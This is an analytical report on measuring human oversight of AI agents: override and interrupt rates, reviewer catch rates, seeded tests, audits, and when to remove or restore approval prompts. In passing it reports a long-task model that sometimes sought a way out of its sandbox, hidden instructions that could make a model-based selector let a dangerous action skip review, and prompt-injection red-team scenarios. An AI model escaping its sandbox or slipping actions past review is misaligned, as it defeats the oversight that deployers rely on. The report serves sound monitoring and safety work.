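Published research mixes these units for good reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts interrupts per turn and automatic approval per session in Claude Code. For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic cannot reliably link requests into sessions, so it samples single tool calls, which it notes gives more weight to agents that make many calls. For example, if one agent makes 900 calls without human involvement and nine others make 100 calls in total, all with human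 involvement, people are involved in 10% of the calls but with 90% of the agents. Anthropic used a model to classify whether a person was involved in each call. The model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the company treats the measured share as an upper bound.

An interrupt doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. When Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally. The agent's own stops also had different causes, with 11% made to get approval or confirmation and 12% to request missing passwords or access. A team that records a reason for each stop can separate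 the agent's errors from other causes, such as a slow server.

### One override rate, several explanations

A reviewer's overrides include bad items correctly refused and good items refused by mistake. Let p now be the share of reviewed items that are bad, which may be far higher than the share among all the agent's actions. The reviewer refuses a share r of the bad items and a share f of the good ones, so the override rate is

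pr + (1 − p)f

A team that knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. All four rows below give a rate of 3%.

| Bad items (p) | Catch rate (r) | False alarm rate (f) | Bad items passed, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 21% | 1% | 7.9% |
| 0% | No bad items to catch | 3% | 0% |

In the first row, the reviewer catches everything. In the second, the reviewer passes 17 bad items in every 100. In the last, the agent makes no mistakes and every override is wrong.

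Tracking the override rate over time doesn't show whether the model or the reviewers changed. Suppose 10% of reviewed items are bad and reviewers catch 60% of them with no false alarms, so the override rate is 6% and 4% of items are wrongly passed. If a better model halves the share of bad items, the override rate falls to 3% and the share wrongly passed falls to 2%. If the reviewers get tired instead and catch half as many bad items, the override rate also falls to 3%, but the share wrongly passed rises to 7%.

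### Better selection raises the rate

The override rate also depends on which actions reach a reviewer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer checks all of them and blocks 10, all harmful, so the override rate is 1%. The team then sends the reviewer only the 100 riskiest actions, which include 18 of the harmful ones. With more time for each, the reviewer blocks 14, all harmful, and the override rate rises to 14%. The number of harmful actions that get through falls from 10 to 6, of which the reviewer missed 4 and never saw 2.

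Most of the improvement comes from the extra attention. If the reviewer still caught only half of the harmful actions they saw, they would stop 9 under selective review, and 11 would get through. That is slightly worse than reviewing everything, but it takes a tenth of the work.

Poor selection can raise the rate too. If the 100 selected actions included only 5 harmful ones and the reviewer caught 4, the override rate would be 4%, four times the rate under full review, but 16 harmful actions would get through. To tell good selection from bad, the team has to check actions that nobody reviewed.

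The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends choosing which actions need human review based on risk, with fixed rules determining the final choice. If a language model made that choice instead, hidden instructions could lead it to rate a dangerous action as safe. The action would then skip review and leave the override rate unchanged.

### Finding out what reviewers miss

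A team can estimate all three unknowns by checking a sample of past decisions. Suppose reviewers answered 1,000 requests and overrode 30. A second reviewer, with more time and no knowledge of the first answers, examines all 30 overrides and a random 200 of the 970 approvals. The second reviewer finds that 24 of the overrides were right and 6 were mistakes. The same reviewer finds that 8 of the 200 approvals were bad, which suggests about 39 bad approvals among the 970.

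The reviewers therefore saw about 63 bad items and caught 24, a catch rate of 38%. They also refused 6 of about 937 good items, a false alarm rate of 0.6%. Nobody could have told from the 3% override rate that reviewers were missing most of the bad items. The catch rate is a rough estimate, though, because it is based on only 8 bad approvals out of 200. It could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 55%, even if the second reviewer made no mistakes.

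Seeded tests measure the catch rate more directly, because the team knows in advance which items are bad. The harness must discard a planted command even if the reviewer approves it. Planted items should be rare, so that reviewers don't come to expect them, and spread across the day, because a morning test can't detect afternoon fatigue.

The test is slow because planted requests are rare. If one request in 100 is planted, a team needs 5,000 requests to collect 50 results, and if reviewers catch 25 of the 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The result also depends on which commands the team plants, as the 89% and 3.9% figures for auto mode showed. Using commands from past incidents keeps the test realistic, and keeping the same mix of difficulty each month makes the results comparable. Some planted commands should be harmless but look suspicious, so that the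 team can measure false alarms.

Teams need to exclude planted requests from the ordinary override rate. If reviewers refuse 30 of 1,000 real requests and 5 of 10 planted ones, counting them together raises the rate from 3% to about 3.5%, and a team could wrongly conclude that the agent has become worse.

A random audit is the equivalent check for actions that skip review. It works well for common problems, such as the harmful project edits that auto mode let through without review in the study by Ji and colleagues, but badly for rare ones. In the selection example, 2 of the 900 unreviewed actions were harmful, and an audit of 100 would miss both 79% of the time. Even if a team audited 300 actions and found no harm, it could conclude only that the harmful share is probably below 1%, which could still mean about 9 harmful actions in 900. A team can audit riskier unreviewed actions more heavily,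 as long as every action has some chance of being selected and the team corrects for the uneven sampling.

Time per decision is easier to collect. If a request takes 20 seconds to read and a reviewer approves it in 2, the reviewer almost certainly didn't read it. A long time is weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, because they may have been doing something else. AWS advises companies to log the reviewer, the decision, and the times of the notification and the answer for each request, and to check these records for signs of fatigue. The software should also record when the reviewer opened the request, because the gap between notification and answer includes any time the request sat unopened. The team should look at the full distribution of times, because an average can hide a reviewer who approves most requests in 2 seconds and spends several minutes on a few.

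The overall override rate can change just because the mix of tasks changes, so it helps to break the figures down by task. Suppose reviewers override 1% of file edits and 20% of payments. With 900 edits and 100 payments, the overall rate is 2.9%. If the next month brings 950 edits and 50 payments, it falls to about 2%, though neither the agent nor the reviewers have changed. Breakdowns by reviewer can also mislead, because the person with the highest override rate may simply receive the hardest requests.

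### When doctors dismiss a warning

Hospitals have studied overrides for much longer than AI companies have. When a doctor orders a drug through a computer, the software may warn about an allergy, a dose that looks wrong or a bad interaction with another drug. In this research, an "override" means the doctor dismisses the warning and orders the drug anyway. The closest equivalent with an agent is an approval, since in both cases a person sees a warning or prompt and lets the action go ahead. Claude Code's 97% approval rate therefore resembles a very high hospital override rate.

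Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. To judge whether the overrides were appropriate, research teams wrote criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and clinical experience, and pharmacists, doctors or other trained staff checked the patients' records. For example, a doctor might dismiss a dose warning because the patient had taken that dose safely before, and the record would show whether this was true. By these criteria, 29.4% to 100% of overrides were appropriate.

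Three of the studies show that the override rate is a poor measure of the quality of the decisions. The last column of the table below multiplies each study's override rate by its share of inappropriate overrides.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Appropriate, among overrides checked | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses in intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | About 10 |
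| Drug interactions in primary care | 60% | 68.2% | About 19 |
| Kidney-related alerts for outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | About 55 |

Doctors overrode dose alerts most often and were usually right to do so. They overrode kidney alerts less often, but made more than five times as many inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts as they did with dose alerts. These per-100 figures are approximate because of how the researchers chose the overrides to check. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the drug-interaction study, took its 496 overrides from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the kidney study, checked 289 overrides by 35 providers.

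The kidney study also shows why breakdowns by person matter. Of the 584 prescribers, 40 received more than 20 kidney alerts each. This group received almost half of all the alerts and overrode 90.5% of the alerts they received, while the other prescribers had an average override rate of 70%. A hospital could start by checking whether these 40 people had stopped reading the alerts or were receiving more irrelevant ones.

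A high override rate sometimes reflects poor alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts, including 182 that doctors had not overridden, and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The study selected drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share across all alerts was probably higher. A doctor could dismiss more than 90% of alerts like these and be right every time. But doctors who get used to dismissing false alerts can overlook real ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. All five studies of patient harm that Poly and colleagues reviewed linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

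Judging appropriateness requires reviewers who agree on what it means. In the studies that measured agreement between raters, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, compared with 0.52 on the same scale for Turan's simulated reviewers. The hospital teams had revised their criteria until they agreed, which probably helped. A company should likewise write down what counts as harmful or unauthorised before asking for second opinions on an agent's actions.

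### Alerts for rates that are too low or too high

Once a team has measured p, r and f, it can calculate the expected range of override rates and investigate when the actual rate falls outside it. Suppose 4% of reviewed items are bad (p), reviewers catch 75% of them (r), and the false alarm rate is 1% (f). The expected override rate is about 4%, or 20 overrides in a week with 500 reviews. With only random variation, most weeks would have between 11 and 29 overrides, so the team sets alerts for counts below 11 or above 29.

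If the reviewers' catch rate dropped to 25%, they would make about 10 overrides a week and set off the lower alert in about three weeks out of five. They would pass 15 bad items a week, up from 5. If the share of bad items doubled instead, overrides would rise to about 35 a week and set off the upper alert in roughly four weeks out of five.

The alerts fail when both changes happen together. If the share of bad items doubles while the catch rate halves, the override rate stays at about 4%, but reviewers now pass 25 bad items a week. Only regular seeded tests or audits would reveal this. Small counts can also trigger false alerts. A reviewer who answers 50 requests a week and overrides at the normal rate will have no overrides in about 13% of weeks, so a lower alert for one person should cover a month or more.

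A low override rate is a reason to run a seeded test and look at decision times. Telling reviewers to override more often would be a mistake, because they could meet the target by refusing harmless actions. Kustomer's *Escalation Rate*, a glossary entry from a customer-service software company, describes a similar risk with targets for fewer escalations, which can lead staff to close cases "on paper" without solving them. If the override rate is high, the team should first get second opinions on the overrides and check whether anyone has changed which actions go to review.

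Interrupt and escalation rates also need alerts for both high and low values. Interrupts may fall because the agent has improved or because people have started leaving it to run overnight. Escalations may fall because someone has added a broad standing rule, or because the agent has encountered a new kind of problem that the old rules don't flag. Prove AI, a software vendor, points out that after the initial set-up, usually nobody is responsible for the definition of an exception and no review of it is scheduled. The escalation rate can then keep falling while the rules become less suitable for the work.

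### The 10% to 15% target

Guides to human oversight often recommend an escalation rate of 10% to 15%. The advice dates back to at least December 2025, when *How to Build Human-in-the-Loop Oversight for Production AI Agents* (Wells, 2025) called this range sustainable for review teams. Wells works in marketing at Galileo, which sells software for monitoring agents. Wells treats 20% as manageable and 60% as a sign of bad settings, but cites no study or data for any of these figures. Wells also says human approval adds 0.5 to 2 seconds per decision, but volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 seconds with the shortest prompt.

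Other writers have repeated the range as fact. *Human-AI Workflow Design*, an online course chapter, states that rates of 10% to 15% are sustainable and that higher rates overwhelm reviewers. It gives no source, and just before this it describes a customer service rule under which people handle 20% to 30% of queries.

The figure may have come from call centres, though there is no evidence that Wells took it from there. Kustomer gives 10% to 15% as typical for a general contact centre, again without a source, but that range mostly describes human staff passing calls to supervisors or specialists. The share of callers who need a supervisor is a poor guide to how many of an agent's tool calls need approval.

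Published escalation rates vary widely. Stealth Agents cites a technical-support benchmark in which staff escalated 28% of incidents. Fitkin's *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human* reports that agents run by customers of the business software company Salesforce escalated 32% of sessions to people, a rate that held steady from February 2025 to April 2026. In OpenAI's illustration of its automated reviewer, only 3 actions in 10,000 (0.03%) led the agent to stop and ask the user. Much of this variation comes from using different denominators. Salesforce divides by sessions in its monitoring software, Kustomer by customer interactions and Wells by decisions.

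Fini's *Escalation rate*, another vendor's glossary entry, notes that no standards body publishes a target, and no published study appears to support 10% to 15%. A single range is unlikely to suit every company, because the workload depends on how many actions the agents take and how long each review takes. The company with 50 agents, which needed five reviewers when it escalated 10% of calls, would need seven at 15%. A company with two such agents could escalate every call and need only two reviewers.

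Adjusting an agent's settings to meet the target could also do harm. Wells advises companies to escalate decisions below a confidence threshold of 90% to 95% at first, then adjust towards a total escalation rate of 10% to 15%. Suppose a software update raises the share of decisions below the threshold from 12% to 30%. To get back to 15%, the team would have to lower the threshold until half of those decisions ran without review.

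## How often people intervene, and how that is changing

A company can't take its target escalation rate from elsewhere, but usage data can show how people supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. The most detailed data comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which used two sources.

One source was Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Because it is Anthropic's own product, the company could follow whole sessions, time each turn and see whether the user interrupted. The other source was Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build agents on its models. Anthropic sampled 998,481 single tool calls from the API, across thousands of customers.

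Anthropic could measure the length of turns directly, but it relied on Claude to judge how complex a task was, why a turn stopped and whether a person was involved in an API call. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. The turn lengths are therefore more reliable than the reasons for stopping.

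### Longer turns, but only for a few

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the larger and more varied group brought shorter jobs. People may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

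Turn length rose smoothly, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Turn length is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. It measures elapsed time, so twenty minutes of waiting for a slow test run counts as much as twenty minutes of difficult decisions. A faster model can also do the same work in a shorter turn, which would hide some of its improvement.

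### What changes with experience

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without manual approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interrupts also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that both interrupt rates are low, since even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted.

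The difference between interrupting 5% and 9% of turns looks larger over a whole session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found about four turns in a typical session. If turns were independent, the chance of at least one interrupt in four turns would be 19% at the lower rate (1 − 0.95⁴) and 31% at the higher one (1 − 0.91⁴). In a long session of ten turns, the chances would be 40% and 61%. Interrupts probably cluster in sessions that are going badly, in which case fewer sessions contain one than these figures suggest.

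Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring.

### Whether experienced users are really watching

Some users must be reading part of what the agent does, because they couldn't correct it in the middle of a turn otherwise. But the same two trends could appear even if no user ever changed their habits.

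The experience data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026. Reaching 750 sessions in that time took an average of about five a day. Such heavy users are unusual and may have interrupted more from the start. For example, if 10% of new users were heavy users who always interrupted 9% of turns, and the other 90% always interrupted 4.6%, the average among newcomers would be about 5%. If only the heavy users reached 750 sessions, the average there would be 9%, even though nobody had started interrupting more often.

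Some evidence suggests that people who struggle leave early. In its June study, Anthropic looked at sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 19% of these sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Giving up on a session could lead someone to give up on the product, though the two aren't the same.

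The two averages also don't show that the same people auto-approve and interrupt. Suppose experienced users leave the agent unwatched in 40% of sessions and interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interrupt rate is 9%, the same as if they had watched every session and interrupted 9% of turns. Anthropic would need to publish the interrupt rate for auto-approved sessions alone to distinguish these cases.

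Experienced users may also give the agent bigger jobs, which offer more chances to interrupt. In the June study, each prompt led to about 5 actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. If turns grew that much with experience, a rise in interrupts from 5% to 9% of turns would be a fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. However, the June study rated people's expertise in the task, not their experience with Claude Code, so the difference in turn length between new and experienced users could be smaller.

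Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain some of the rise in interrupts, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. It also warns that the pattern may not hold outside programming. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal argument may take as much expertise as writing it.

### Why turns stop

Besides the 500,000 interrupts, Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns. These were the common reasons on each side:

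| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share of that side's stops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Claude | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Claude | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| Claude | To get approval or confirmation | 11% |
| The user | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
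| The user | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| The user | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 32% of interruptions that made a correction or added context clearly involve a supervisor spotting a problem, and some of those just supplied a detail the person had forgotten to mention. If the shares hold for experienced users, about 3% of their turns end in a correction or added context, and about 1.5% end because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't split the reasons by experience, so the extra four percentage points could come mostly from corrections or mostly from people losing patience with longer jobs.

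Requests for approval are a small share of the stops Claude initiates. An operator could prevent some of the others, such as those for missing passwords, by setting up access before the work begins. The largest group of stops may come partly from Plan Mode.

### Questions on the hardest tasks

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This figure is easy to mistake for a comparison with how often people interrupt. For that comparison, Anthropic says in its detailed results only that Claude asks "more frequently" than people interrupt, and that Claude's questions increase faster than people's interruptions as tasks get harder.

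A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose Claude asks in 4% of turns on simple tasks and 9% on complex ones, while people interrupt in 3% and 6%, respectively. Claude's rate more than doubles from simple to complex tasks, rising faster than people's rate. But on complex tasks, Claude asks only one and a half times as often as people interrupt.

Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may still ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments. The caution is sensible because agents missed many gaps in the experiments with hidden information. Conditions have also changed since February, because auto mode discourages clarifying questions.

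### Agents that other companies build

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Anthropic can't check the second explanation because it doesn't know how long API users have worked with agents.

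These shares are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates online comments handles text written by people who aren't supervising the agent. The shares could also be too low, because customers may review an agent's work afterwards in a system that Anthropic can't see.

About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending emails to customers. Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 and 7.7. Few groups scored high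 on both, and many of the riskiest looked like security tests. Anthropic also can't tell whether anyone carried out the cryptocurrency trades.

### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, though Claude judged both the difficulty and the success.

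Interventions per session can fall while interrupts rise with experience, because the two figures count different things. At an interrupt rate of 9%, a session would need 60 turns to reach 5.4 interrupts, so "interventions" probably includes ordinary follow-up messages as well. Interrupts per session can also fall while the rate per turn rises, if sessions get shorter. A 20-turn session with interrupts in 5% of turns averages one interrupt, while a 10-turn session at 9% averages 0.9.

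The decline could come from better models or from employees learning to write clearer requests. Staff at an AI company also have unusual access to help and unusual reasons to trust the product, so their figures are a poor forecast for other companies.

### Long research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

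OpenAI presents this as evidence that agents still need significant steering. But the figure counts successful tasks in which someone intervened, and some of those might have succeeded without the intervention. A researcher may have stepped in to change the plan, or to speed up something the agent would have finished anyway. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, whether or not anyone intervened.

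Longer tasks would involve more interventions even if people stepped in at a constant rate. If there were a 10% chance of an intervention for each hour the work would take a person, 47% of six-hour tasks would involve at least one, compared with 10% of one-hour tasks. OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with agents that rarely need help at any given moment.

### A steady rate with far more hand-overs

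Salesforce (2026) confirms that the escalation rate mentioned earlier held steady at 32% for customer service conversations between February 2025 and April 2026. It gives no monthly values, so readers can't see how much the rate varied.

Salesforce says that agents handled 170 times as many chats by the end of the period, so people received many more hand-overs even though the rate held steady. At a hand-over rate of 32%, a company that went from 100 agent chats a day to 17,000 would see daily hand-overs rise from 32 to 5,440. The web version of Salesforce's index instead reports a 170-fold rise in the share of service sessions that agents handled. If that is correct, agents must have started with less than 0.6% of sessions, and many of the sessions later handed over would have gone to a person even without agents.

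The average agent went from two skills to six during 2025, so the rate may have held steady because agents improved while taking on harder questions. Salesforce instead treats the steady rate as a sign that customers trust the agents. The data covers only businesses that had agents running in every month of the period, so it would exclude any company that switched its agents off because they escalated too much.

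Salesforce also reports that agents solved seven in ten chats without human help. Together with the 32%, these account for nearly all chats, so those counted as solved may include some that customers closed in frustration.

### Managing many agents at once

The newest figures come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's October study of its own workforce. It reports that by August, agents working interactively with employees did six hours of work for every hour the employees worked. An employee who only supervised could give each hour of agent work ten minutes of attention. OpenAI's research organisation reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August, which would allow about 19 minutes, although the two companies may count agent time differently.

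Anthropic's employees can't read everything their agents produce, which would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Wilmers and colleagues found that people turned instead to "meta-work": monitoring agents' progress and building tools that show what they are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* dates the rise from autumn 2025 to spring 2026.

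This measures how people use Claude, not how often they intervene. An employee who asks Claude to build a dashboard for ten other agents adds a session of meta-work without intervening in any of those agents' sessions. A good dashboard might even reduce interventions, because the employee would open only the sessions that need attention.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much agents produce. But the waiting doesn't necessarily mean that employees are overwhelmed. If someone runs five agents and each waits 80% of the time, on average one is working at any moment, which may be as much as that person wants. A session left open over lunch would presumably count as waiting too.

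Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the paper doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. What the 80% means for a hand-over policy depends on the answer. If an idle agent costs almost nothing, the company can let it wait for a careful answer. If the delay holds up other people's work, the company has a reason to have agents ask fewer questions or to find more people to answer them.

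### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

| Series | What it counts | Divided by | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Turns that a person interrupted | All turns | 5% for newcomers, about 9% with experience |
| Claude Code users | Sessions with no manual approval | All sessions | About 20% for newcomers, over 40% with experience |
| Public API customers | Tool calls with a person involved | All sampled tool calls | 73% |
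| Anthropic staff | Human interventions | Sessions | 5.4, falling to 3.3 |
| OpenAI researchers | Tasks with at least one intervention | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Over half |
| Salesforce customers | Chats passed to a human agent | Chats that AI agents handled | 32% |
| Anthropic staff | Sessions spent on meta-work | Interactive sessions | 10%, rising to 22% |

The 9% for Claude Code users is a share of turns, while the "over half" for OpenAI's researchers is a share of tasks, so the two figures could describe the same behaviour. For example, a person who interrupts 5% of turns will interrupt at least once in 51% of tasks that take 14 turns. Converting one figure into the other would require the number of turns in each OpenAI task and a shared definition of an intervention.

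Even companies studying the same product can define a turn differently. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which combines Claude Code records with GitHub data, defines a turn as the activity between one human input and the next. Anthropic counts a turn as ending when Claude stops. If Jellyfish treats the answer to an approval prompt as human input, it would count a job with five such prompts as six turns, while Anthropic would count one, and turns would look much shorter in the Jellyfish data.

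The people differ as much as the units. A customer asking for a refund wants the problem solved and may ask for a human immediately, while an OpenAI researcher chose to use the agent and knows how to redirect it. Either could bring in a person more often even if the agent were no worse.

Anthropic followed its February study with one in June that measured who makes the decisions in a session rather than how often people interrupt. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user controlled execution and about 16 when Claude controlled planning. An interrupt rate can therefore miss a user who steers most of the work through typed requests.

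The February figures also predate the change that made auto mode the default, so a new user who never approves actions by hand may now just have kept the default settings. To continue the February series, Anthropic would have to count auto mode sessions separately from sessions in which neither a person nor an automated system checks the agent's actions.

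## Reducing and restoring human approval over time

People approve fewer actions by hand as they get used to an agent, but familiarity doesn't show that the approvals were unnecessary. A deployer (the company or person that puts an agent to work) needs a better reason to drop an approval step, usually a record of similar actions that went well. How much that record justifies depends on how many actions it covers, whether anyone would have noticed a failure, and what has changed since.

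### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent asks before it deletes any branch from a developer's laptop, and the team wants to drop the prompt. It could proceed in this order:

1. Define the class of actions narrowly. "Delete one named local branch that also exists on the server" works, because these deletions can go wrong in only a few ways. "Run a shell command" doesn't, because it covers both listing files and erasing a disk.
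2. Choose the highest acceptable failure rate before looking at any results.
3. Check what happened after each action. For a deletion, someone could look for lost work a week later.
4. Calculate the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible.
5. If that rate is below the limit, drop the prompt for one group of developers, and later for everyone.
6. Keep checking a random sample of the actions that now run without approval.

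For the fourth step, let p be the chance that an action in this class fails. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n checked cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

p = 3/n

Three hundred cases without a failure therefore give a bound of 1%, and a team that wants a bound of 0.1% needs 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases, so the team would then need about 475 cases in total to get back to 1%.

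Restarting the count after each failure defeats the test, because even an agent that fails on 1.5% of deletions will eventually complete 300 in a row without a failure, on average after about 6,100 deletions. Old failures should stay in the count unless the team has fixed their cause. Near-identical cases also make the record look stronger than it is, since 300 deletions by one script in one afternoon may provide little more evidence than a single deletion.

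### When refusals are the only record

A log of approvals is easier to get than a set of checked outcomes, but a failure appears in the log only if the reviewer caught it. With a catch rate of r, the team sees failures in a share pr of cases, so the bound becomes

p = 3/(nr)

If reviewers catch 13.6% of the actions they should refuse, as Anthropic's testers did, then after 300 approvals without a refusal the team can conclude only that at most about 7% of the agent's actions should have been refused. The team would need about 2,200 approvals without a refusal to lower that bound to 1%.

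A log of approvals with no refusals can show that the prompt isn't worth its cost, even if the reviewer's catch rate is unknown. If p is the probability that a proposed action is bad, r is the probability that the reviewer catches a bad action, and L is the loss it would cause, a review prevents an expected loss of prL. After n approvals without a refusal, the 95% upper bound on pr is about 3/n, so dropping the prompt saves money if 3L/n is less than the cost of a review. For an action that could lose $1,000 and a review that costs $2, this takes more than 1,500 approvals.

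The remaining risk depends on the reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer was catching 90% of bad actions, those 1,500 approvals imply an expected loss of at most about $2.22 per action without a prompt. If the catch rate was 13.6%, the expected loss could be as high as $14.71. A team with the weaker reviewer could still remove the prompt, but it would need to replace it with a backup or a narrower permission.

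### Why a new model, tool or task weakens the record

A new model can make an existing safety record unreliable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached a limit of their sandbox, while a model trained for very long tasks often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out. Clean runs under the earlier models therefore reflected how soon those models gave up as well as how strong the sandbox was. A company with 10,000 such runs could have put the chance of an escape below 0.03%, but it could not have relied on that estimate for the new model.

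A new tool can have the same effect. An agent's record of deleting branches with a tool that accepted one name at a time doesn't cover deleting them with a shell that accepts patterns. Tasks can change more gradually, because people who trust an agent after easy clean-ups start giving it harder ones. The team should record the model version, the tool and the kind of task for each case, so it knows which cases still apply.

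A team can still use the old model's record by giving each case less weight. If each counts as a fifth of a case, 300 clean cases count as 60, and the bound rises from 1% to 5%. Another 240 clean cases with the new model would bring it back to 1%. The weight is a guess, and for an action that could do serious damage, the team should start again from zero.

### What should bring approval back

| Trigger | What to look for | Response |
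|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | Harm above an agreed size, or a near miss that only luck prevented | Restore approval at once for that class and any other with the same weakness |
| More errors in audits | For example, two or more failures in a month's sample of 100 | Restore approval while the team finds the cause |
| A changed environment | A new model, tool, permission or kind of task | Require approval until new cases bring the bound below the limit |
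| A falling catch rate | The automated reviewer stops fewer planted commands | Send the affected class to people, or block it |

If the failure rate stays at 0.5%, the audit trigger in the table will go off by chance in about 9% of months. If the rate rises to 2%, it will go off in about 60% of months, so a team may need two or three months to notice. Some false triggers are acceptable, since a needless month of prompts usually does much less harm than a month of undetected failures. A team can therefore restore approval on weaker evidence than it needed to drop it.

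If the human reviewers' catch rate falls instead, the team should send them fewer requests, give them more time, or remove the agent's ability to take the action.

### Claude Code's change of default

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval prompts in stages with auto mode as Claude Code's default. Users who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Most of the company's other Claude apps were to follow in October.

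Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and relied mainly on the tester experiment and the comparison of flagged sessions. It didn't set a limit on the failure rate for each class of action. Comparing overall safety is a reasonable test for replacing one reviewer with another. But people may still do better on some classes of action even if auto mode is as safe on average, so a company would still need to test the actions it cares about most.

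Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its models with 72 scenarios in which outside material contained hidden instructions. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the upper bound on its rate of successful attacks would be about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. With auto mode off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the drop to zero in auto mode could be due to chance.

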